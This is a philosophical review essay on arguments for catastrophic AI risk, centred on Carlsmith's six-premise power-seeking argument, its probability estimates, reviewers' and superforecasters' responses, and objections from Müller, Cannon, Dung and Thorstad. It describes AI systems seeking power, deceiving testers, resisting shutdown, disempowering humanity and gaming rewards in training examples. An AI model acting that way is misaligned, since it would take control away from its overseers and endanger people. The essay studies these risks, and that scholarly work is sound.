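Müller and Cannon think the standard argument equivocates on "intelligence". In their view, both premises are true, but the word changes its meaning between them, so the conclusion doesn't follow. An argument would make the same mistake if it used "bank" to mean a lender in one premise and the side of a river in the other.

In the singularity claim, Müller and Cannon say, "intelligence" means *general intelligence*, the whole range of human mental abilities and more. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as something that greatly outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest". In the orthogonality thesis, the word means *instrumental intelligence*, skill at finding means to a given end. Müller and Cannon believe that each premise is true in the sense of "intelligence" it uses. If general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality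 thesis applies only to that part and doesn't show how the rest of the machine's mind would affect its goals.

Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, starting with general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, decide that some are wrong, and change what they do. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see that as a waste of a life. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a more intelligent being could not do the same, so they think the orthogonality thesis would need substantial new arguments.

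Suppose instead that "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises. Programs already play chess and Go far better than any human, and they endanger nobody, because they have no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, a chess program would have to step outside its original problem and realise that electricity and opponents exist, and that it cannot win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon compare this to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child can see that winning isn't the point.

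Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can widen its view that far would stop short of questioning its own goal. They imagine a vastly improved Go program, AlphaGo+++. On the usual account, it can work out that it might win by bribing its opponent, or that killing everyone would improve its chances, but it cannot think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this distinction arbitrary.

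They consider two defences of it. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so the machine has nothing to discover. They object that nobody had stated or justified this assumption as part of the argument. The second is that the machine might see what is right and not be moved by it. They reply that this claim would need its own defence and would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary. They conclude that there is as yet no sound argument for existential risk from AI, but allow that they could be wrong and that powerful systems with only instrumental intelligence might still do very great damage.

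### Would a superintelligence change its mind?

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) answers that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, and that Müller and Cannon treat it as a thesis about abilities. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any philosopher and still want only paperclips. It could understand that killing people is wrong, just as a historian can explain the rules of medieval chivalry without feeling obliged to follow them. So a defender of the thesis can accept that AlphaGo+++ could have every thought on the list.

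This answers the charge that the line is arbitrary, but Müller and Cannon could still expect the machine to act on what it understands. Häggström explains why it might not, using Bostrom's point that a machine has reason to keep its final goal. If a paperclip machine considered protecting ecosystems instead, it could compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would produce, so it would nearly always keep the goal it has. He allows exceptions. For example, the machine would agree to change its goal if a stronger AI promised a permanent heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips in return and threatened to destroy every paperclip it found if the machine refused.

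Häggström admits that this reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a fixed final goal of this kind. The assumption would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent being could discover them, and whoever knew them was compelled to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it, but he thinks we should lower our estimate of the risk to allow for it. Even if it were true, we might not be safe. If the true morality required us to maximise pleasure, a superintelligence might have a duty to replace human brains with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

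According to the survey Dung cites, about 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accept or lean towards objective moral truths, and about 41 per cent favour the view that sincere moral judgements motivate. If those opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both, but Dung thinks that believers in moral truth are less likely than others to hold the second view. More importantly, he argues that the second view would not protect us. Its defenders know that somebody can teach moral philosophy and be entirely unmoved by it, but they say that such a person is not making genuine moral judgements. They would say the same of a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, so the machine would not refute their view.

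Dung's best case against Müller and Cannon therefore works without settling what morality is. But it still has to explain why humans change their deepest aims. Dung suggests that our final goals may be drives such as breathing and eating, which we don't revise. That is doubtful, since hunger strikers at least override the drive to eat. He suggests more convincingly that people and AI systems develop so differently that intelligence might constrain our goals but not theirs. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, engineers can choose almost any reward and train a system to earn it very well. For example, a program playing a racing video game may drive in circles collecting points without finishing the race.

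Dung acknowledges that this may not carry over to a system able to handle a wide range of real-world tasks, because learning that much might only be possible with certain kinds of reward. The philosopher Peter Railton raises a more specific doubt. He suggests, partly from evidence about psychopaths, that sensitivity to moral considerations and to other facts may develop together, in which case a highly capable system would tend to acquire both. Railton's claim is about what is likely, so showing that an immoral superintelligence is possible doesn't answer it. The distinction between ability and motive supports the argument for AI risk only if training can produce one without the other.

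In their survey article *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini argue more simply that history offers vivid examples of people, generally intelligent by anyone's definition, who threatened large parts of humanity without the self-examination that Müller and Cannon describe. They ask why we should expect machines to be different if general intelligence often goes together with dangerous goals in humans.

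Tyrants who never reformed are a strong objection to the claim that an intelligent being can be expected to correct its own worst aims. They are a weaker objection to the claim that a being far wiser than any human would do so, since they may have been bad at moral reasoning. Few of them wanted everyone dead, either. But Müller and Cannon also use humans as evidence, and they can't count the people who reformed and ignore those who never did.

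The examples also suggest how to remove the equivocation. Dung notes that the orthogonality thesis may be stronger than the claim that a superintelligence could have bad goals, and the argument needs only the weaker claim. We could replace the second premise with "A superintelligence might well have, and keep, goals incompatible with human survival", using "superintelligence" in the general sense throughout. The argument would then need evidence about which goals training produces and whether they survive reflection, which Bostrom's definition of intelligence can't supply.

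## 2021 to 2025: Carlsmith's six premises

In April 2021 Joseph Carlsmith published an argument about which goals training is likely to produce and what people would do about bad ones. It came out of Open Philanthropy's "Worldview Investigations" project, but he stated in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that the "rough, unstable" views were his own, not the foundation's. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the version he later posted on the preprint server arXiv, sets out what he sees as the core argument for worrying about AI and gives a probability for each step. He says he cares less about the final number than about helping people disagree productively.

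### Planners that understand power

Carlsmith did not want the argument to depend on superintelligence, so he described a weaker kind of system with three properties.

*Advanced capability* means that the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. The system does not have to excel at virtually everything, as Bostrom's superintelligence does, and it can consist of many smaller systems working together.

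*Agentic planning* means that the system makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, qualifies, but a thermostat does not. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request does not qualify either, unless it chooses what to write in order to promote an objective of its own.

A system has *strategic awareness* if its model of the world is good enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power. Such a system could predict the consequences of resisting a shutdown as accurately as a person could, and would use that prediction in its plans. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board. Müller and Cannon's chess program would also need strategic awareness before it became dangerous.

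Carlsmith calls machines with all three properties APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". He deliberately set the standard low, so some APS systems might not pose much of a threat, even collectively. A person who readily accepts that APS systems are coming should be correspondingly less sure that they will overpower us.

### The argument, step by step

Carlsmith chose 2070 as his date because he and many of his readers could expect to live long enough to see whether he was right. By then, he argues:

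1. It will be possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause, between them, more than a trillion dollars of damage.
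5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the probability of feasibility at 65 per cent. He relied mostly on other research at Open Philanthropy, including Ajeya Cotra's model, which put the chance of "transformative" AI by 2070 at more than 65 per cent. In late 2026, when AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, his figure looks much too low.

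He uses "incentives" in a broad sense. If people want tables, and the cheapest way to make a table is from flammable wood, then manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables even though nobody wants a fire. Companies might likewise build strategic planners because training them is the cheapest way to get some other ability. More often, he expects, they will want the planning itself, since running a business or a research programme seems to require it. He put this premise at 80 per cent, leaving the other 20 per cent mainly for the possibility that collections of specialised systems will do the work just as well.

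The third premise is that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth deploying. Difficulty in building safe systems would not lead to disaster if unsafe ones looked so bad that nobody used them. Carlsmith expected alignment to be difficult because machine learning selects systems that do well on some measurable test, and engineers don't directly control or understand the objectives that result. But a system only has to behave well in the situations it will meet, and its owners can monitor it and limit what it can do. A dangerous system might also pass its tests by deceiving people. Carlsmith thought this possible, but only under fairly specific conditions. The system would have to care about what happens after testing, gain something from being deployed, and avoid detection. Companies could also deploy a dangerous system without being deceived, because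 it was very profitable and they overestimated their control over it, or because a competitor was about to deploy one. Carlsmith assigned the premise 40 per cent.

The trillion dollars in the fourth premise is in 2021 money, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith put the chance of damage on this scale at 65 per cent. It might not happen, mainly because smaller accidents, or "warning shots", would frighten people into taking precautions first.

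Disempowerment requires much more, and Carlsmith gave it a probability of 40 per cent. A system seeking power would need to get money, computers, and people or machines to work for it while others tried to stop it. A system that outperforms the best individual experts may not outperform governments and companies that have AI systems of their own. People have also held back from technologies before. Nuclear accidents contributed to a retreat from nuclear power in some countries, and scientists don't clone human beings. Carlsmith thought these defences could fail if AI improved too quickly for anyone to learn from the accidents, if safer methods cost more than dangerous ones, or if misaligned systems behaved well until they had a good chance of winning.

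Carlsmith gave the last premise 95 per cent and admitted he had not thought about it much. His definition of existential catastrophe, adapted from Toby Ord, requires only a drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so people could survive one. He thinks sharing power with AI systems might be right, and that some of these systems may deserve moral consideration, but he wants people to choose that future knowingly and not have it forced on them.

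### Multiplying the credences

A *credence* is a degree of confidence expressed as a probability. Each of Carlsmith's credences assumes that all the earlier premises are true. His 40 per cent for alignment difficulty, for example, is the probability in a world where APS systems are feasible and there are strong incentives to build them. In an appendix he leaves out the incentives premise, and there his figure for alignment difficulty falls to 35 per cent, because without strong incentives fewer dangerous systems would look attractive to deploy. Since each number already takes account of the ones before it, he can multiply them:

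| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | Probability that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises. Expecting advanced AI sooner cannot fully explain the increase, because becoming certain of feasibility and changing nothing else would have raised the product only to 7.9 per cent.

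Because the result is a product, changing one credence changes it in proportion:

| Change to one credence | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Incentives: 100% instead of 80% | 6.4% |
| Feasibility: 100% instead of 65% | 7.9% |
| Alignment difficulty: 80% instead of 40% | 10.3% |
| Catastrophe: 40% instead of 95% | 2.2% |
| Disempowerment: 5% instead of 40% | 0.6% |

Alignment difficulty and disempowerment are therefore the first premises to examine when judging whether Carlsmith was too worried or not worried enough. He was least sure of these two, and revising them could change the total most. His probabilities for incentives and catastrophe were already so high that raising them makes little difference.

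Carlsmith made a similar check, putting his lowest reasonable numbers into every premise and then his highest, and got totals of about 0.1 and about 40 per cent. He also said that his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. More generally, he worried that very specific pictures of the future are usually wrong, and that most of the people he discussed AI risk with had, like him, chosen to work on it.

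### What changed from Bostrom's version

Carlsmith's fifth premise is about power-seeking "in aggregate", so many systems with different owners and goals could together disempower humanity. His argument does not require a single machine with Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. It does not require an intelligence explosion either, so somebody who accepts Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis can still accept all six premises. Carlsmith does think rapid improvement would make matters worse, because it would leave people less time to correct mistakes, cause more general upheaval and turn a short lead into a larger advantage.

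Carlsmith also wanted to respond to several writers, including Ben Garfinkel and Tom Adamczewski, who had suggested in 2019 that the arguments for AI risk had drifted over time. He saw some drift, but he thought the basic idea had stayed much the same, namely that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and that bad objectives would give them reasons to disempower us. He did not consider claims about a sudden or concentrated takeoff essential. This is doubtful as a description of *Superintelligence*, because Bostrom relies on the takeoff to explain how one machine could gain control. Carlsmith's version is better described as a repair that keeps the instrumental convergence thesis and removes the part critics found hardest to believe.

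He also relies less on the orthogonality thesis. In a footnote he notes that the thesis is compatible with a strong correlation between intelligence and goals in practice, a point he says he first heard from Chalmers. He argues instead from what machine learning tends to produce, which avoids the gap between possible and likely goals that weakens Bostrom's argument and the two-premise version.

The premises about incentives and trillion-dollar failures bring economics and politics into the argument. The two-premise version leaves out who would build a dangerous machine and why they would turn it on. In Carlsmith's version, companies have to want such systems, misjudge them or feel forced to deploy them, and governments then have to respond badly to a series of costly accidents. People can therefore reduce the risk without solving the technical problem, for example by making companies liable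 for damage or agreeing internationally to slow down.

Carlsmith's probabilities let readers compare their estimates in a way that Bostrom's "plausible default outcome" does not. Two people who both call catastrophe plausible may disagree by a factor of fifty without realising it. When Rohin Shah summarised the report for the Alignment Newsletter, he chose his own probabilities before looking at Carlsmith's and arrived at 3 per cent. He then thought he had been too optimistic about high-impact failures and raised his estimate to about 4 per cent.

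### The reviews

Open Philanthropy sent the draft to outside readers and asked them for probabilities as well as comments. According to its *Alignment report reviewer questions*, even rough numbers are better than words like "plausible" or "significant risk". Twelve reviewers let the foundation publish their comments, two of them anonymously. Their overall estimates ran from 0.00002 per cent, from Thorstad, to more than 77 per cent, from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Half were at 2 per cent or below.

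Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to 21 "superforecasters", people with exceptional records at predicting events. Carlsmith reports their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The table shows these answers and a selection of the reviews, in per cent. The "product" column is the six credences multiplied together, and the last column gives the forecasters' own overall estimates.

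| Forecaster | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Superforecasters (median) | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
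| Joseph Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 44 | 65 |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. Combining their figures for the first three with his for the last three gives 10.3 per cent, twice his original estimate. They thought it more likely than not that dangerous systems would be easier to build than safe ones, but expected people to cope. They gave about a 10 per cent chance that misaligned AI would do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and about half a per cent that it would disempower everyone.

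Carlsmith lowered his estimate slightly in response. The written arguments mostly did not persuade him, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions decades ahead. He was particularly unwilling to defer to them on the last premise, since whether losing power would be a catastrophe is largely an ethical question. But he conceded that higher estimates from them would have made him more worried, so to be consistent, he had to lower his own at least a little.

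Some reviewers disagreed with Carlsmith for reasons that can't be seen in their probability estimates. The philosopher David Wallace gave feasibility only 10 per cent, but was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about both high-impact failures and disempowerment. He suspected that nobody could build an APS system without first learning a great deal about how AI systems come to have goals. Companies have since built very capable agents that are still hard to interpret, which is evidence against his suspicion. Leopold Aschenbrenner thought that even AI systems nobody managed to correct would probably have values only subtly different from ours, and possibly better ones. Ben Levinstein pointed out that people might hand power to AI voluntarily.

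Garfinkel, who worked on AI governance, questioned Carlsmith's definition of planning, and the two argued about it in the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. AlphaGo normally simulates many possible continuations before it moves, but its neural network can also choose a move directly, without any search. Garfinkel thought only the searching version planned, because it would play better with more time to think. Carlsmith thought any system plans if its output depends on something like internal simulation, even if more time would not help it. Carlsmith's argument is strongest for systems that simulate the results of their actions, because that is how a machine would discover that power is useful. The disagreement matters less now, since leading models reason at length before answering and usually do better when they have longer.

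### Do six steps make the answer too low?

The most common objection to the method is that splitting a prediction into many steps pushes the final probability down. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any single claim more than about 90 per cent. Six claims at 90 per cent each multiply to 53 per cent, so a person who would have put the conclusion at 80 per cent can end up well below that without noticing. People also find it hard to fully imagine that all the earlier premises have come true. If misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, governments have evidently been coping badly, and that should raise our estimate of disempowerment by more than most people would intuitively raise it.

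The forecasters' estimates give some evidence of this bias. Garfinkel was surprised when his numbers produced 0.4 per cent, since he would have guessed closer to 2 per cent. Kokotajlo's credences multiply to 44 per cent, but his overall estimate was 65 per cent, and he gave the multiple stage fallacy as a reason. The superforecasters' credences imply about 0.2 per cent, but they gave 1 per cent when estimating the probability that all the premises are true.

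Soares and Lifland objected to the argument's direction as well as its length. Carlsmith asks what has to go wrong for us to lose control, but one could equally ask what has to go right for us to keep it. If safety required six things to go right, and each had an 80 per cent chance given the ones before, our chance of safety would be 26 per cent. Neither list is more natural than the other, and the choice affects which side seems to have the burden of proof.

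Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He noted that catastrophe could happen in ways his premises leave out, for example if somebody built APS systems out of scientific curiosity, so the product is a lower bound, and he suggested adding a percentage point or two. But he argued that a short list can hide conditions that are necessary, and that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better. His appendix restates the argument in three premises, with credences of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again gets about 5 per cent. He also rewrites it as a list of ways things could turn out fine. This doesn't answer Soares, because the steps are the same, with each probability subtracted from 100. Carlsmith doubted that the exercise did much good, since he had grown used to thinking in six premises. When Garfinkel later said that the structure might have biased his estimate downward, Carlsmith replied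 that he was sympathetic to that possibility too.

The bias is probably real, but it is small compared with the other disagreements. Most of the overall estimates in the table match the product. The exceptions are Kokotajlo's, which is about one and a half times the product, and the superforecasters', which is about five times the product. Soares's overall estimate was more than three million times Thorstad's.

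### Thorstad's complaint

Nearly all of the gap between Thorstad's and Carlsmith's estimates comes from two premises. Thorstad gave alignment difficulty 0.1 per cent and disempowerment 0.5 per cent. If he had given both 40 per cent, as Carlsmith did, and kept his other figures, his total would have been 0.7 per cent. In his review, Thorstad objected to how little support some of the premises had, not to how Carlsmith combined them, and he asked for a positive argument that AI systems would seek power.

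Thorstad developed the point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), after Carlsmith's argument had appeared as a book chapter. He calls the six premises "a leading formulation" and accepts that power would help agents with many different goals. Like Gallow, he denies that they would therefore try to get it, and he adds that other values can hold an agent back. He says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Carlsmith's argument depends on the claim that AI systems would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, which Thorstad calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit".

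Saying that the systems will be misaligned is not enough to defend it, because a system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned too, and nobody would fear it. The argument needs systems that give little weight to the harm of disempowering us, or that value something else enough to outweigh everything we would lose. Thorstad thinks the standard evidence for misalignment falls far short of showing this. In one example, researchers rewarded an agent for minimising the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. Both were very simple systems that had no understanding of what their makers wanted.

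Thorstad argues that language models are different because they understand ordinary moral reasons. He tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with a scenario from Stuart Russell, in which a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to run more trials. The model refused on the grounds that it should not cause unnecessary harm.

The test shows that the model could identify the right answer, but Carlsmith's worry is about what a system would do with real power and a real reward for cheating. A deceptive system would give the same reply as an honest one. Dung's distinction between understanding morality and acting on it applies here too. Still, Thorstad is right that the old examples come from systems too crude to tell us much about capable ones, and that anyone who predicts extreme behaviour should give evidence of extreme goals, not just imperfect ones.

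Thorstad's objection would weaken some of Carlsmith's premises more than others. The objection concerns "a wide range of intelligent agents", but high-impact failures require only that *some* deployed systems seek power, perhaps a few badly trained ones with many copies. The argument for alignment difficulty needs a more general claim, because if extreme power-seeking were rare among the systems that training produces, companies could easily avoid it, and safe systems would not be "much harder" to build. So if Thorstad is right, the most vulnerable estimate is the 40 per cent for alignment difficulty, for which Carlsmith gives considerations on both sides but no calculation.

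Carlsmith had already allowed for part of the objection about degree. He wrote that a system might seek power in unintended ways and still be unwilling to harm people directly, because training had removed its worst tendencies. He also wrote that confusion about concepts such as "objective" was one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead. Both points support keeping the later credences well below certainty, as he did, but they don't supply the positive case that Thorstad wants.

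### From draft to book chapter

Carlsmith drafted the report in 2021, revised his estimate in May 2022 and posted a version to arXiv that June. In 2023 he cut the text to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, an open-access collection edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad on the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is a key moral priority of our time. Oxford University Press published the book in 2025, with Carlsmith's chapter titled "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI". The chapter brought his argument into peer-reviewed philosophy. One of the book's editors had earlier reviewed the argument and given it the lowest probability of any reviewer.

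The chapter keeps the six steps, the date of 2070 and the rule that each premise assumes the earlier ones. Its statement of the argument, as Thorstad quotes it, is simpler. It refers to "relevantly powerful and agentic" systems, a phrase from the longer version's abstract, while that version's full list of premises spells out the three APS properties. The fourth premise mentions "high-impact ways" of seeking power but omits the trillion-dollar threshold. The chapter also ends more vividly. In the 2021 version, Carlsmith closed his discussion of probabilities by saying that "the issue seems serious". In the chapter's conclusion, which he quotes in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he writes that some of us are learning to build "something akin to a second advanced species" that we may be unable to control.

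Other writers have simplified the argument further. Thorstad labels each premise and turns them all into unconditional claims. This works for checking whether the conclusion follows, but anyone who wants to multiply the probabilities has to put the conditions back. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reduces the argument to four steps: some AI systems will be capable enough to threaten our existence, some of these will develop misaligned goals, some of those will seek power, and this will lead to human disempowerment and catastrophe. This version leaves out the incentives, the comparison between safe and unsafe systems, and the date, which moves the argument back towards Bostrom's. Someone who reads only this version will not learn that companies and governments get several chances to prevent the disaster. A survey article in *Philosophy Compass* repeats the estimate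 of more than 10 per cent, while the Stanford Encyclopedia's bibliography omits Carlsmith.

Researchers have found Carlsmith's argument useful as a template. *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, lists his then forthcoming chapter beside *Superintelligence* as an example of "threat modelling", a rigorous account of how a particular danger might arise. It cites Chalmers separately, on how fast AI will improve. The separation suits the two arguments, since Chalmers gives reasons to expect superintelligence, while Carlsmith explains why systems that may fall short of it could still be expected to cause trouble.

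Forecasters have used Carlsmith's estimate as well as his premises. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists debated the chances of various disasters, the background material for the AI questions included his estimate alongside Ord's figure of 10 per cent. One participant, who put extinction from AI at 22 per cent, suspected that many others had treated these two estimates as the pessimistic extreme and were reluctant to go above them. If so, other people's forecasts were lower because of a figure that Carlsmith had called unstable and offered as a lower bound.

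Funders paid to have the argument checked, which is its clearest connection with grant-making. Open Philanthropy, which employed Carlsmith while he wrote it, commissioned the first reviews. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the superforecasting project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding when FTX collapsed.

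## 2024 to 2026: survey articles, the rewritten Stanford entry and newer handbooks

In 2024 the survey journal Philosophy Compass published an article entirely about the arguments for AI risk, written by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers at Oxford and one at Rutgers. They leave aside the dangers of people misusing AI or making mistakes with it, though they do not claim that those dangers are smaller. Vold and Harris had counted races and weapons as separate routes to catastrophe, but in this article competition matters mainly as a reason why somebody might release a dangerous system.

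The survey reviews two arguments. It calls the power-seeking argument the "Problem of Power-Seeking". The other, the "Singularity Hypothesis", is the claim that AI will improve rapidly once it can contribute to AI research. Power-seeking is the main argument, and the singularity matters because it is one way of getting systems powerful enough to be dangerous. The encyclopedia entries of 2018 to 2021 put the singularity first, and the two-premise version used it as a premise. A reader who thinks the intelligence explosion is a fantasy could dismiss those versions straight away, but not this one.

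### Four questions about power

The survey divides the power-seeking argument into four questions:

1. Why might AI systems seek power? Resources, self-improvement and survival would help with most goals, as the instrumental convergence thesis holds.
2. Why might they get it? They might be far more capable than people, there might be a great many of them, or people might hand power over.
3. Why would that lead to catastrophe? Powerful systems might take resources that people depend on, or disable people who could interfere.
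4. Why would anyone build and deploy them? Some people would ignore the danger, competitors would hurry, and a system might look safe until its release.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini prefer the term "supercapability" to superintelligence, because a system needs only the skills that bring power, such as making money or designing weapons. They also describe two other ways AI might gain power, neither of which requires a superhuman system. Software costs little to copy, so a company with one capable system could soon run a very large number of copies, which together might be powerful even if no single copy could outwit a government. People might also give up power voluntarily, for example when an army lets AI control its drones.

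Most of Carlsmith's six premises reappear somewhere in these questions, in a different order:

| Carlsmith's premise | Where the survey covers it |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | Mostly assumed, with support from the Singularity Hypothesis |
| Incentives | Why would anyone build and deploy such systems? |
| Alignment difficulty | Why might AI seek power? Also the part of the deployment question about systems that only look safe |
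| High-impact failures | No question of its own |
| Disempowerment | Why might AI get power? |
| Catastrophe | Partly under why power would lead to catastrophe |

The last row matches least closely. Carlsmith asks whether permanently losing power would be a catastrophe for humanity. In the survey, the question is what powerful machines would do to us, and threats to human autonomy and potential count as catastrophic from the start, so Carlsmith's question hardly arises.

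The more important missing row is Carlsmith's stage in which misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage and governments either respond or fail to. Without it, the argument goes straight from systems that seek power to systems that have it, and a reader could easily assume that nobody gets a chance to correct the problem after the first damage.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini consider the objection that people design AI systems and can regulate them, and that a catastrophe would be bad for business. They answer that designers may be unable to foresee misbehaviour. In one experiment, researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped in training, but it kept picking them up where there were no monsters and doing so wasted time. It developed this habit even though nobody had rewarded it for the wrong thing. This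 supports the claim that training can produce unintended aims, although collecting unneeded shields is a long way from the extreme goals that Thorstad wants evidence for. The answer also concerns what developers can know before deployment, whereas Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises are largely about what people do afterwards.

The survey does not reproduce Carlsmith's six premises. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini cite Omohundro and Bostrom for what they call "the standard argument" that AI would seek power. They cite Carlsmith for particular points, including competition between developers, the meaning of "alignment" and the usefulness of systems with goals. So although the survey's questions resemble those in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a reader would think of the argument as Bostrom's, with later improvements.

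### Will the systems have goals?

Two of the survey's criticisms apply to nearly every version of the argument. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel pointed out in 2015 that our safety depends on the goals real systems will have, which human intentions, training methods and technical limits will constrain. The orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses are about goals in general, so even if both are true, we could learn little from them about the systems companies build, just as a truth about most possible animals might not hold for dogs. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini think that defenders of the argument should say more about likely goals or explain why goals might be close to arbitrary. They give the same advice to Gallow, whose proofs assume that a machine's desires are a random sample.

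The other criticism is that the argument assumes AI systems will have goals. One defence is based on consistency. A trader who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples would pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the fruit she started with and less money. According to *coherence arguments*, an agent can be sure of avoiding such losses only if it maximises expected utility, which means always choosing the option with the best average result by its own standards. On this view, advanced AI will avoid such losses, so it will maximise expected utility and therefore have goals.

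Bales and the philosopher Elliott Thornley have both criticised this reasoning in their own work, partly because the link between avoiding exploitation and maximising utility is less simple than it looks. Carlsmith offers a more practical defence, that systems with goals are useful, so people will build them or training will produce them. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that people could and should build advanced AI without goals of this kind. The survey was finished in early 2024 and could cite only early examples of systems with goals, such as Auto-GPT, a program that gave ChatGPT internet access and let it work through tasks. Since then, companies have put so much effort into agents that Carlsmith's prediction about incentives looks right.

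Kirk-Giannini gave a talk later in 2024 at a workshop in Australia, and MINT Lab's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk* (2024) prints the abstract. He calls the Problem of Power-Seeking "the most influential argument" for catastrophic risk from AI, credits it to Bostrom and Yudkowsky "among others", and refers to it in his title as the "traditional" argument. He says recent work challenges its basic assumptions but concludes that there is still cause for serious concern. He co-wrote the survey, so he is hardly an independent source on the argument's influence. His choice of names is more informative, because he knew Carlsmith's work well and still traced the argument to its older sources.

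### The singularity in a supporting role

The survey's discussion of the Singularity Hypothesis concentrates on Chalmers and Bostrom, whose arguments it describes as still the most influential among academic philosophers. It restores the qualifiers that the 2018 Stanford entry dropped, putting "before long", "soon after" and "absent defeaters" in brackets after the premises.

The survey also weakens Chalmers's definition of AI+, from a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human to one that "surpasses most humans". This makes his extension premise easier to accept and his amplification premise harder to accept. A machine could be more intelligent than most people but worse at designing AI than the best engineers, in which case it would not start a series of ever better machines. For the first premise, the survey gives Chalmers's argument from evolution and adds the rapid progress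 of deep learning, but it leaves out brain emulation, on which he had mainly relied. The update is sensible, since companies build AI by training it and not by copying brains, but a student would not learn Chalmers's main reason from the survey.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini also raise a problem that Chalmers's critics had mostly overlooked. Under his proportionality thesis, design ability rises in proportion to intelligence, so *C* = *a* × *I*, where *C* is the capacity to design intelligent systems, *I* is intelligence and *a* is a positive number. This makes sense only if intelligence is a quantity that we can multiply. If we could only rank machines, as we might rank runners by finishing order without timing the race, we could say that the third machine is more intelligent than the second, but not that it is 10 per cent more intelligent, or that its lead is as big as the second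 machine's lead over the first. Chalmers needs leads of a definite size, because each machine in his series must be more intelligent than its designer by at least a fixed amount.

Müller had questioned in his 2020 entry whether we can rank all intelligent agents on one scale. The new objection would apply even if we could. It also applies to Chalmers's version about a single ability, such as programming, unless that ability has a natural unit. The recent estimates of returns to AI research do have such a unit because they measure software efficiency, which doubles when a program needs half as much computing power for the same result. How much more capable a system becomes with each doubling is a separate question.

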